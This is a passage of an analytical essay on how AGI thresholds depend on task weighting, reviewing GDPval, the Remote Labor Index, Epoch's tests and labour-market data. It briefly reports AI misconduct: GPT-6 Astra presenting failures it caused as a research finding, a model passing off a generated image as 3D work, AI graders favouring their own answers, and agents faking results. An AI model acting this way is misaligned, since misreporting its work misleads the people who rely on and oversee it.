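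Counting fields instead of money still gives tasks weights, which depend on how the fields are divided. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a five-level scale of generality by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in which an agent reaches the fourth level when it can operate across the majority of human cognitive task domains. Dividing law into ten domains while leaving medicine as one would give law ten times the weight of medicine in that count.

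### Ninety-five per cent commerce

The same arithmetic shows that a system could do most of the work in an economy, by weight, and still be unable to do any of the tasks most relevant to power. Suppose, with invented figures, that commercial tasks carry 95 per cent of the weight and power-relevant tasks, such as planning a military campaign, carry 5 per cent. A system that could do only the commercial tasks would still cover 95 per cent of the total. The example assumes that the two groups do not overlap, although in practice work such as programming belongs to both.

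A hypothetical AI system, Merchant, outperforms people at every commercial task and fails every power-relevant one. A second, Strategist, does the opposite. The table shows the share of the total weight given to tasks at which each system outperforms people.

| System | Commerce 95%, power-relevant 5% | Commerce 5%, power-relevant 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | 95%: qualifies | 5%: does not qualify |
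| Strategist | 5%: does not qualify | 95%: qualifies |

Under the commercial weights, Merchant is AGI and Strategist is a narrow tool. Reversing the weights reverses the verdicts. Each set of weights suits a different question. A finance ministry forecasting tax revenue should use something like the first, and a general staff assessing which system would help an enemy more should use something like the second. It is a mistake to use a verdict reached with one set of weights to answer the other question.

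Merchant would keep its status under large changes to the weights. It fails tasks worth 5 per cent of the weight and could fail up to about 50 per cent and still qualify, so disqualifying it would mean moving about 45 per cent of the weight onto tasks it fails. Economists debating whether to weight tasks by wage bills or value added would probably never disagree by that much. But the same margin makes the definition almost insensitive to whether a system can do power-relevant tasks. If Merchant learned to do all of them, its score would rise from 95 to 100 per cent and its status would stay the same. Mastering these tasks changes the verdict only for a system that scores between 45 and 50 per cent from commerce alone, so the test could omit them for any other system and reach the same conclusion.

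### If abilities rise and fall together

Merchant and Strategist may be impossible to build. If the abilities that make a system good at commerce also make it good at strategy, every real system will be good at both or bad at both, and the choice of weights will matter little. This is the main objection to the argument, and it has some merit.

Some comparisons don't depend on weights. If one agent does better than another at every task in a set, it scores higher whatever their weights. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humans are more general than fruit flies. That comparison makes sense even though, as the page concedes, there is no mature formal theory of generality and no known way to quantify environments.

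However, a comparison that needs no weights works only for a limited set of tasks, so it still depends on which tasks are chosen. Leike and Hutter prove that across all computable environments no agent beats another everywhere, because for any agent one can construct an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else. A human is more general than a fruit fly over the tasks people care about, but not over every task somebody could define.

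The reply has a respectable basis in psychology. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. Two IQ tests with different mixes of questions can therefore rank people in much the same order. Legg and Hutter's expectation that the choice of reference machine would matter little for highly intelligent agents is an early version of this idea applied to machines.

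The reply succeeds when a system performs about equally well on every task, because the weights then have little effect on its average. If each task is scored out of 100 instead of pass or fail, changing the weights can change the average by at most the share of weight moved, multiplied by the gap between the system's best and worst scores. Reversing the commercial weights in the example moves 90 per cent of the total. That would change the average of a system that scores between 70 and 80 on everything by at most 9 points, while Merchant, which scores 100 on some tasks and 0 on others, loses 90 points.

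In real tests, the weights can change which method ranks first. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) compares methods for finding the right skill for an AI agent to use. One method leads when a certain group of queries has no weight, and another leads when that group has at least half the weight, even though every method's answers are the same in both cases.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, examined a public leaderboard that ranks language models by their scores on six tests. The scores overlap so much that they estimate the six tests provide about as much information as two independent ones, which is the sort of pattern we would expect if the reply is right. But when they chose the weights at random, the model in first place changed 38 per cent of the time. The model that led with equal weights ranked 441st out of 4,576 on the mathematics test, which is still in the top tenth. The reply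 therefore holds up better for broad comparisons than for picking a winner.

When abilities are correlated, changing the weights is also less likely to alter how models rank than whether they pass a threshold. For example, three hypothetical models might score 60, 70 and 80 on commercial tasks and 20, 30 and 40 on power-relevant ones. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, and the third model ranks first under any weights. But its average is 78 when commercial tasks get 95 per cent of the weight and 42 when power-relevant tasks do. If the pass mark is 50, the model counts as general under the first weighting but not the second.

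The Charter's definition sets a threshold, so a market-weighted test would be a good guide to power-relevant abilities only if they reached human level at about the same time as economic ones. Whether the two rise together is a question for evidence, but even if they do, they could reach that level at different times. If strategic ability lagged behind commercial ability by five years, a system could pass the test five years before any system could plan a campaign better than a general. If strategic ability came first, such a planner could already be in use before any system passed the test.

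## How is the economy turned into test tasks, and what is lost on the way?

Testing whether an AI system meets the Charter's definition requires turning the economy into a list of tasks that a machine can attempt and a person can grade. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a prominent attempt from OpenAI, describes a test of 1,320 tasks from 44 American occupations in the sectors that contribute most to GDP.

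OpenAI used GDP and wages to choose the occupations in GDPval, then gave each occupation the same weight, so despite the test's name, its score doesn't measure a share of GDP. Each step in building the test also leaves out part of the economy, and the final set of occupations includes no soldiers or legislators.

### Choosing the occupations

OpenAI's researchers first selected the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5 per cent of US GDP, measured by value added in the second quarter of 2024. Within each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. Retail trade supplied only four, bringing the total to 44. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

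| Sector | Share of GDP | Occupations chosen | Their combined wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estate, rental and leasing | 13.8% | 5 | $62bn |
| Government | 11.3% | 5 | $118bn |
| Manufacturing | 10.0% | 5 | $199bn |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 8.1% | 5 | $741bn |
| Health care and social assistance | 7.6% | 5 | $586bn |
| Finance and insurance | 7.4% | 5 | $407bn |
| Retail trade | 6.3% | 4 | $583bn |
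| Wholesale trade | 5.8% | 5 | $259bn |
| Information | 5.4% | 5 | $36bn |

The nine sectors produce 75.7 per cent of GDP, so the test leaves out nearly a quarter of the economy from the start, including construction, farming and mining. In a longer version of the paper, published in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Patwardhan and colleagues say they did not have the budget to collect tasks from every industry, or from more than five occupations in each. The 44 occupations they kept are about 6 per cent of the 761 that remained after they removed catch-all categories such as "Life Scientists, All Other".

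A sector's share of GDP can be very different from what its chosen workers earn. Real estate contributes the most to GDP, yet workers in its five occupations together earn about a twelfth as much as those in the five from professional services. Much of the value added in real estate is rent, which goes to building owners.

The test assigns an occupation found in many sectors to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation. General and operations managers, who have the largest wage bill of the 44 occupations at $477 billion, are therefore assigned to retail, as are private detectives. The experts who wrote the tasks needed experience in both the occupation and its assigned sector, so the managers' tasks are more likely to be about running a shop than, for example, a shipyard.

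### What makes a job digital

To decide whether an occupation was mostly digital, the researchers used O\*NET's task lists and its surveys of workers. The surveys give each task a rating for how often workers do it (up to 7), how important it is to the job (up to 5), and how many workers consider it relevant (up to 100 per cent). OpenAI's researchers divided each rating by its maximum and took the average:

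task score = (frequency/7 + importance/5 + relevance/100) / 3

A task's weight within its occupation is its score divided by the total score of all the occupation's tasks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then labelled each task either "primarily manual/physical" or "primarily digital/knowledge work". The occupation's digital share is the total weight of its digital/knowledge-work tasks, and it had to be at least 60 per cent.

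Rental clerks only just qualified. O\*NET lists 16 tasks for them, and GPT-4o labelled ten as digital, including answering the telephone and working out charges, but labelled greeting customers and inspecting rental items as manual. The ten digital tasks carry 63.9 per cent of the weight, compared with 62.5 per cent by a simple count, so the ratings hardly affected the result. The weights of the 16 tasks range from 4.8 to 7.0 per cent.

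"Digital" is a misleading name for this measure, because GPT-4o had to choose between manual work and knowledge work, and much work is neither manual nor done at a computer. Registered nurses are rated 81 per cent digital, supervisors of police and detectives 76 per cent, and child and family social workers 92 per cent. Patwardhan and colleagues checked the measure against an established economic classification of work and found that occupations with higher digital shares involve more non-routine thinking and less manual work. This is good evidence that the measure identifies knowledge work, but the classification's category of non-routine thinking includes dealing with people, which GDPval mostly leaves out.

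Researchers can also turn the same surveys into very different weights. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, studied 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot to see which occupations AI might help with. Their weight for a task is

2^importance × relevance

so a task that workers rate 5 for importance gets 16 times the weight of an equally relevant task that they rate 1. Under OpenAI's formula, if both tasks had the highest possible ratings for frequency and relevance, the more important one would get only about 1.4 times the weight. Tomlinson and colleagues chose an exponential because they thought the five-point scale covered an extremely broad range that a linear reading would compress. That seems reasonable, since the most important part of a surgeon's job surely matters more than five times as much as the least important. But nothing in the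 surveys shows that each extra point should double the weight.

Neither formula uses prices. The ratings also compare tasks only within a job, so a concierge and an air traffic controller can both give their main task a 5. Comparing tasks across jobs requires another set of weights, and the choice of those weights also affects the findings. When Tomlinson and colleagues weighted occupations by employment, they found a weak correlation of 0.13 between pay and how applicable AI was to the job. When they weighted all occupations equally, the correlation rose to 0.17 for what users were trying to do and 0.32 for what the AI did. The difference came mainly from sales and office jobs, which employ many people at fairly low pay and involve a lot of work that AI can help with.

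### From a job to a test task

OpenAI recruited people from each occupation to write tasks based on their own work. They had at least four years' experience, and 14 on average. For each task, they supplied a request, usually some reference files, and a finished piece of work. One accounting task is to write a profit-and-loss report on a music tour. At least three human reviewers checked each task. The full set has at least 30 tasks for each occupation, and OpenAI released five per occupation, 220 in total.

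The researchers gave each task a dollar value by multiplying the hours an expert would need by the occupation's median hourly wage. In the public set, the values range from about $13 to $4,114, with an average of $398 and a median of $175. They are estimates of what the labour costs, which may be far from what the finished work is worth to the buyer.

Much of each job is lost at this stage. GDPval leaves out physical tasks and work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, personal information, specialist company software or communication between people. Registered nurses qualify for the test because they earn $323 billion in total and GPT-4o labelled most of their tasks as digital, but the test can include only the part of their work that produces a file. Weighting nursing by its full wage bill would therefore credit a system that writes good care plans with the value of looking after patients.

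Some of this work may be testable by other means. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) takes the method of choosing tasks by their contribution to GDP and applies it to physical work. It combines data on each occupation's tasks and wages with data on the time people spend on everyday activities, and uses the results to choose simulations for testing robots.

GDPval also gives the system all the information it needs at the outset, whereas employees often have to work out what the task is. OpenAI's researchers tested how much this mattered by cutting the requests to 42 per cent of their original length, removing details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. An ordinary GDPval score therefore probably overstates how well a system would handle a vague request from a manager.

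GDPval's public tasks involve 208 of 1,470 O\*NET tasks (14 per cent) and 26 of 41 broad work activities (63 per cent), such as analysing data. The 1,470 are presumably the tasks of the chosen occupations, because Tomlinson and colleagues count about 19,000 in the whole database. The public set covers about 1 per cent of that total. Its coverage of activities is the better argument for GDPval's breadth, since a system that can analyse data for one occupation can probably do some of the same work for another.

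### How experts grade the work

Graders from the relevant occupation saw the request and the files, then ranked several unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by AI models. A comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every public task three times, and three people graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model.

In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, winning or tying 47.6 per cent of its comparisons. Later models have passed that score. Counting ties makes the test easier than the Charter's definition, which requires a system to "outperform" people. The grading was also less blind than the researchers intended, because a model's style could reveal its identity. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, occasionally referred to itself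 by name.

Human graders scored 71 per cent on a measure of agreement that gives full credit when two graders reach the same verdict, half when only one declares a tie, and none when they choose opposite winners. Two graders picking winners by coin toss would score 50 per cent, so the graders agreed more than chance would predict, but only modestly. Random disagreements largely cancel out over 1,980 comparisons, but the effects of shared tastes do not, so a model that lays out its slides attractively may gain an advantage throughout.

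OpenAI also built an automatic grader, which is much cheaper than human experts and agreed with them 66 per cent of the time, close to the rate at which the experts agreed with each other. However, the grader runs on GPT-5, and it agreed with them less often when grading OpenAI's own stronger models. The researchers note that models often favour their own answers, and they still recommend human grading.

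Work that loses in GDPval can still be usable. When other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23 per cent of cases they preferred the model's version. About 29 per cent of the verdicts were bad or catastrophic, including about 3 per cent that were catastrophic, meaning that using the work could cause serious harm. The win rate counts all these losses equally, although an employer would care much more about a wrong diagnosis than a dull report.

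Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time and money the models could save. If nobody checked the results, GPT-5 finished tasks 90 times faster than experts and at a small fraction of the cost. But an expert needed 109 minutes on average to review a piece of work. When an expert reviewed one attempt by GPT-5 and redid whatever was not good enough, the process was only 1.12 times faster and 1.18 times cheaper than having the expert do everything. With the older GPT-4o, it was slower than the expert working alone.

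### The missing weights

OpenAI used the market to select GDPval's tasks but did not weight them by market value. The public set has five tasks from each occupation, so each occupation accounts for 2.3 per cent of the headline win rate. Concierges, who together earn $1.8 billion a year, count as much as general and operations managers, who together earn 265 times as much.

A Stanford-led team has since added market weights. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, wanted to know how much economic value AI systems produce for the energy they use. To average results across the 44 occupations, they gave each occupation the weight

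(sector's share of the nine sectors' GDP) × (occupation's share of the workers in that sector's chosen occupations)

The weights exclude wages because each task's dollar value already depends on the median wage, and using wages twice would give well-paid occupations extra influence. That reason is sound when tasks are valued in dollars, but it does not apply to someone who only wants an average win rate.

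An invented example with three occupations shows how much the choice can matter. In it, real estate produces 70 per cent of GDP and professional services the other 30 per cent. The win rates include ties.

| Occupation | Sector | Workers | Average pay | Win rate | Equal weight | Wage-bill weight | GDP weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental clerk | Real estate | 30 | $40,000 | 20% | 33.3% | 15% | 52.5% |
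| Property manager | Real estate | 10 | $80,000 | 60% | 33.3% | 10% | 17.5% |
| Software developer | Professional services | 40 | $150,000 | 80% | 33.3% | 75% | 30% |
| **Average win rate** | | | | | **53%** | **69%** | **45%** |

Rental clerks get three quarters of real estate's 70 per cent GDP weight, because they make up 30 of the 40 workers in the real estate occupations. The system does best at software, so it scores highest when the weights come from wages. Its score falls below half when the weights come from GDP, because most of the weight then goes to a sector that produces a lot but employs few people.

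The real GDP weights have similar effects. Concierges and recreation workers together get 3.9 per cent of the weight, more than software developers, who get 3.2 per cent. If the weights came from wage bills, software developers would get 8.0 per cent, and concierges and recreation workers together would get 0.4 per cent. Few people would choose the GDP weights to measure which work matters most, although the weights follow from a reasonable rule.

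The choice of weights made almost no difference to the average win rate of GLM 5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In Zeinali and colleagues' results, it wins or ties about 58 per cent of the time whether occupations are weighted equally, by GDP or by wage bill. Its win rates in individual occupations range from 20 to 100 per cent, but the differences happen to cancel out. For example, general managers and nurses both account for large shares of the wage bill, but the model's win rate is high on general managers' tasks and low on nurses' tasks. These figures rest on only five tasks per occupation and an AI judge, which agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons.

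This is evidence against worrying too much about how the tasks in GDPval are weighted, but it doesn't apply to the tasks GDPval leaves out, because they get no weight however the included tasks are reweighted.

Weighting by dollars instead of wins changes where AI looks most useful. GLM 5.2 won or tied 96 per cent of the time in personal service work, such as planning trips, and 69 per cent of the time in engineering. But engineering tasks take longer and pay better, so the model produced about $205 of net value per engineering task and only $54 per personal service task. GLM 5.2 was the most capable model, but Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model from Google, was more efficient, producing 56 per cent of GLM 5.2's net value with 23 per cent of the energy.

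Zeinali and colleagues also compared GLM 5.2 with experts who used AI themselves. The model then won or tied about half as often, and its net value per unit of energy fell by 70 per cent. The Charter's definition does not specify whether the humans can use AI. If they can, the standard rises whenever AI tools improve, so a system could get better every year without ever outperforming people at most work.

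### Soldiers and legislators

Tests built from O\*NET cannot include the military work that the Charter's definition covers. O\*NET's *Browse by Job Family* lists 19 military occupations, including infantry officers, special forces and command and control specialists, but their entries contain no task data. O\*NET's *Military Enlisted Tactical Operations and Air/Weapons Specialists and Crew Members, All Other* states that "O\*NET does not collect data on military occupations" and refers readers to the armed services.

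The wage statistics have the same gap. GDPval takes its wage bills from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, an official survey of US jobs and pay. Tomlinson and colleagues report that this survey has no employment data for military occupations, and they had to omit those occupations from their own study because of both gaps. A test built from these sources therefore gives soldiers a weight of zero, regardless of their pay or the importance of their work.

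The armed forces do appear in GDP. National accounts value most public services at what they cost to provide, so government's 11.3 per cent includes military pay. In Zeinali and colleagues' weights, that whole share goes to the five occupations that OpenAI chose for the government sector:

- compliance officers, who earn $33.8 billion in total;
- administrative services managers, $32.0 billion;
- child, family and school social workers, $24.1 billion;
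- supervisors of police and detectives, $17.0 billion;
- recreation workers, $11.5 billion.

The output of the US Army therefore adds to the weight given to organising activities at a leisure centre. In OpenAI's first results, the strongest models came close to matching experts in the government sector. That result covers only these five occupations and doesn't show that models could run a state. Of the five, only police supervisors have much to do with the state's use of force, and GDPval tests models on the document work in that job.

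Legislators are missing too, probably because there are so few of them that the rule about wage bills excluded them. They earn much less in total than the country's compliance officers, although a vote on whether to go to war may matter more than a year of compliance work. The lack of O\*NET ratings for legislators' tasks did not by itself keep them out, because software developers also lack ratings and OpenAI's researchers included them by using substitute weights, based on how often each task appeared in O\*NET's lists.

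Two other rules, both sensible for a public test, also exclude tasks relevant to power. OpenAI told its experts not to submit confidential material, and it left out dangerous or clearly harmful types of task. A task that involved planning a missile strike or running a spy would usually break both rules.

GDPval includes some work that armies need. Software developers, mechanical engineers, purchasing agents and shipping clerks are among its 44 occupations, and OpenAI's experts included former employees of the Department of Defense, the Air Force and the arms manufacturers Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. A system that does well on these tasks would be useful to a defence ministry, but the headline score does not separate them from the rest. The occupations closest to the use of force, police supervisors and private detectives, together account for only 1.6 per cent of the total under Zeinali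 and colleagues' GDP weights.

### Would a bigger test solve this?

Not all of these gaps are mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues call GDPval "a limited, initial cut of knowledge work tasks", and they plan to add more industries, more interaction and more realistic context. They built it to measure economically relevant abilities before they show up in employment or growth statistics. For that purpose, starting with the best-paid knowledge work in the largest sectors is a sensible use of a limited budget.

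Other researchers have already broadened the set. Zeinali and colleagues describe GDPWorks, a collection of 83 new tasks made by the data company Snorkel AI. It adds 36 occupations, including environmental scientists, bioinformatics scientists and purchasing managers, for a combined total of 80. The tasks are also more demanding. The median task takes an expert 4.0 hours and comes with six reference files, compared with 2.3 hours and one file in GDPval's public set. GDPWorks is not weighted by GDP, and the results in *Joules-to-GDP* do not use it.

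With more money and time, researchers could fill most of the civilian gaps. They could add construction managers and teachers from O\*NET, test physical work in simulations, and let systems ask questions. They could also add legislators, using substitute weights like those for software developers. But a test that covered every O\*NET occupation with task data would still leave out soldiers. To include them, its designers would need task lists from the armed services, pay figures from outside the usual wage survey, and a safe way to test work that is often secret and dangerous.

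## How much paid work can AI systems do in late 2026?

GDPval prices each task by multiplying an expert's hours by a typical wage. Other researchers have used work that clients commissioned, which already has a price. SWE-Lancer, a test that OpenAI researchers published in 2025, used freelance software engineering jobs worth about $1 million in total. It scored models by the fees they would have earned, so one expensive feature could count for more than dozens of cheap bug fixes.

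*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea beyond software to 240 complete freelance projects, drawn from 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. The categories include architecture, product design, game development, video, audio and data analysis. Each project consists of a client's brief, the files needed for the job, and the finished work of a paid professional. The professionals reported that the projects took more than 6,000 hours and cost $143,991 in total. The median time was 11.5 hours and the median cost was $200, but a few projects took over 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

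The researchers at the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI hired 358 freelancers and bought samples of their past work. The researchers left out physical work, jobs that need a team or conversations with the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. An agent that completed every project could therefore still be worse than people at a lot of remote work.

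Three people compare each AI submission with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The graders agreed 94 per cent of the time, but high agreement was easy to achieve in 2025 because almost every submission failed. Two graders who each passed 2.5 per cent of projects at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI submissions become more complex.

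### From 2.5 to 41.3 per cent

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six of the projects, or 2.5 per cent. They were worth $1,720, or 1.2 per cent of the total value. Counting money instead of projects already changed the rankings. Grok 4 completed five projects worth $858, while GPT-5 completed only four, worth $1,180. Many of the failures were basic, such as corrupt files or a video that ran for 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

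By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 15.8 per cent, almost twice Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The first published figure, 16.1 per cent, covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. A Chinese news article, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), reports that Fable 5 would have scored 14.6 per cent even if it had failed all the remaining projects.

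Four months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, equivalent to 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 per cent.

Some of the rise in scores since 2025 probably comes from giving the agents more help. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second AI agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Patwardhan and colleagues had found a similar effect on GDPval, where prompting GPT-5 to check its work rigorously made it inspect the appearance of its files far more often and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. A company using AI could give it the same help, so the later scores are a fair measure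 of what AI can do. But comparing them with the 2025 scores overstates how much the models themselves improved.

### Why the tests disagree

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to automate its own staff's work by testing six models on 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee, but Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

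The best scores on other tests vary widely. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that the best AI agent scores about 75 per cent on tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. The best model scored 12 per cent on the test introduced in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026).

| Test | Work | Score |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Banking, law and consulting tasks | 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
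| Epoch's October test | 11 tasks from one research organisation | 65% of requirements (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |
| GDPval, public tasks | Self-contained tasks from 44 occupations | About 58% wins or ties (GLM 5.2) |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| GDPx | Specialist work such as chip design and cybersecurity | 12% (best model in early November) |

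In autumn 2025 the best model won or tied nearly half of its GDPval comparisons, while the best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the Remote Labor Index. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the gap to the content and context of the tasks. GDPval includes many documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index has many more 3D models, animations and other files that an agent can check only by using specialist software. The agents' few successes in 2025 included written reports, logos and simple audio editing. They did badly at architecture and game development, where they often could not see their own mistakes.

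Supplied context probably explains less of that gap, because both tests provide a brief and the necessary files. It matters more at Epoch, where models have to gather context themselves and exercise judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of answers so low that 22 per cent of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

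The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index does not fall as projects get longer. Length therefore probably doesn't explain the difference between the GDPval and Remote Labor Index results, although GDPval tasks take an expert 7 hours on average and Remote Labor Index projects take 28.9. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

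The share of work that an AI system completes successfully can depend heavily on the standard for accepting it. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65 per cent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet 65 per cent of them on average, but it will meet all ten only about 1.3 per cent of the time (0.65¹⁰). If its chance on each requirement rises to 95 per cent, it will meet all ten about 60 per cent of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows how a model can score well on a checklist and still produce almost nothing that a client would accept, and how acceptance rates can rise quickly once most individual mistakes are gone.

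Ties do not explain the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, because both headline scores count them.

Some scores also depend on AI judges. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, while human graders gave it 6.3 per cent, and it gave Opus 4.8 more than twice its human-graded score. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. Judging a 3D project requires opening the file and inspecting the shapes, which AI agents do poorly. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. GLM 5.2's score of 58 per cent on GDPval also comes from an AI judge. GDPval's files are mostly easier to inspect, but the score is still less reliable than a human-graded one would be.

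The ranking of models can change from one test to another. Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many Remote Labor Index projects as Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 remains ahead on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval that ranks models against each other (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). On AA-Briefcase, another test of knowledge work, Opus 5.5 leads when a judge compares finished work, but Fable 5.2 more often meets the written requirements (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

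Test designers also sometimes leave out tasks that AI can already do. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing such tasks keeps a test useful for finding weaknesses, but the score then understates how much of the original work AI can do.

Kan and colleagues think that choosing fields by their share of GDP is a mistake, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the best models pay for themselves. They therefore exclude insurance, as well as government and real estate, which together produce about a quarter of US GDP. Their choice is still based on markets, but it depends on what AI might earn in future rather than what the economy produces now. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2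 Astra had become the new leader by late November.

### Effects on pay and productivity

The freelance market began to change before AI agents could do many complete projects. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study of 2.3 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026 by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles. The study found that demand fell by about 7 per cent in the kinds of work most exposed to AI. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rates became better ones.

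No agent had a published score above 4.2 per cent on the Remote Labor Index before the July 2026 update, so if AI caused the fall in demand, it probably helped clients or cheaper freelancers with parts of the work without replacing anyone outright. AI also creates paid work. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

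Any gains are harder to see in company accounts. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports that the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, found flat profit margins and flat inflation-adjusted revenue per worker at 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. This is evidence against a large gain in profits so far, but it doesn't rule out a gain in productivity. If competition forces companies to pass their savings on to customers, revenue per worker can stay flat while each worker produces more. Labour's share of national income is also an ambiguous measure of automation, because it can fall when software replaces workers or when profits rise for an unrelated reason.

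One reason why test scores can rise for a long time without much economic effect is that somebody has to check the work. Suppose a client lets an AI system try a project first and hires a freelancer if the result isn't good enough. This saves money on average only if

p × H > A + C

where *p* is the chance that the AI system succeeds, *H* is the freelancer's price, *A* is the cost of the AI attempt, and *C* is the cost of checking it. With invented prices of $600 for the freelancer, $100 for the attempt and $60 for the check, *p* must be above 27 per cent. At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8 per cent, the client would spend $665 per project on average and be better off without AI. At Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3 per cent, the average would fall to $512.

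This client would therefore save nothing as the system improved from 2 to 26 per cent, but would start saving money once it passed 27 per cent. Windfall Trust describes a theory that automation will arrive later but faster than people expect, and a break-even point like this could produce that pattern. The client also has to know which projects suit the system and notice when it has faked a result.

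The cost of an attempt varies too. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task on a coding test at one setting and $44.70 at its highest setting, where it scored lower than at a cheaper one. Companies need time to learn how cost and performance vary by setting. Fable 5.2 came out only on 9 November, so earlier economic data cannot show its effects.

### Is that most of the work?

Fable 5.2 completed 41.3 per cent of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index, which falls short of "most" if that means more than half of them. If the projects are treated as a random sample of similar work, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, so the score is still below half. If Fable 5.2 only matched the professional on some of the projects it completed, the share on which it outperformed the professional is lower still.

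Fable 5.2's share of the projects' total price is uncertain because it depends on which 99 projects it completed. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, so the 99 cheapest are worth at most $19,800, or 14 per cent of the total. The more expensive half are worth at least $120,000, so the 99 most expensive projects are worth at least 99/120 of that, or $99,000, which is more than two thirds of the total. The 2025 results suggest that the real figure is towards the lower end, because each of the six agents tested then had a share of the money that was less than half its share of the projects. But those agents completed so few projects that the pattern may not have lasted.

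GDPval provides the best evidence that AI systems outperform people at most economically valuable work. GLM 5.2's win rate of about 58 per cent in Zeinali and colleagues' results hardly depends on the weights, and the strongest closed models would presumably do better. But a win rate doesn't measure the share of tasks at which a system outperforms people. A system could win 58 per cent of comparisons by being slightly better than experts at every task, or by always winning on 58 per cent of tasks and always losing on the rest. Because the rate includes ties, the system might not outperform experts at most tasks at all. The evidence supports the narrower claim that AI can match experts about half the time or more on self-contained knowledge work. When the experts use AI themselves, GLM 5.2's success rate falls by about half, so it does not meet even that standard.

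Epoch's results suggest that AI systems cannot do most whole jobs. The models it tested fell short of the employee standard even on separate tasks, and a job also requires someone to decide which tasks need doing. But Epoch is one small and unusual employer, so its results don't settle the question for occupations with more routine work. The answer is also no if "most" refers to the work that AI already does in the economy. Most companies still have the same revenue per worker, which would be very unlikely if they had handed most of their work to AI.

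No test can settle the question for the whole economy, whether we weight work by headcount, hours, wage bill or value added. The tests omit most physical work and most work that consists of dealing with people, and both employ many workers. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 outperformed other leading models, and most AI systems built for robotics, on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, but that comparison does not include a human builder, nurse or cook. If we weight work by headcount, a system would have to outperform people at much of this physical and interpersonal work to pass, and there is no evidence yet that any current system can. If we weight it by wage bill, well-paid desk work counts for more, so a system could pass sooner, but calculating its score would require results for all the occupations that the tests omit.

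## Does the price of a task show how much depends on it?

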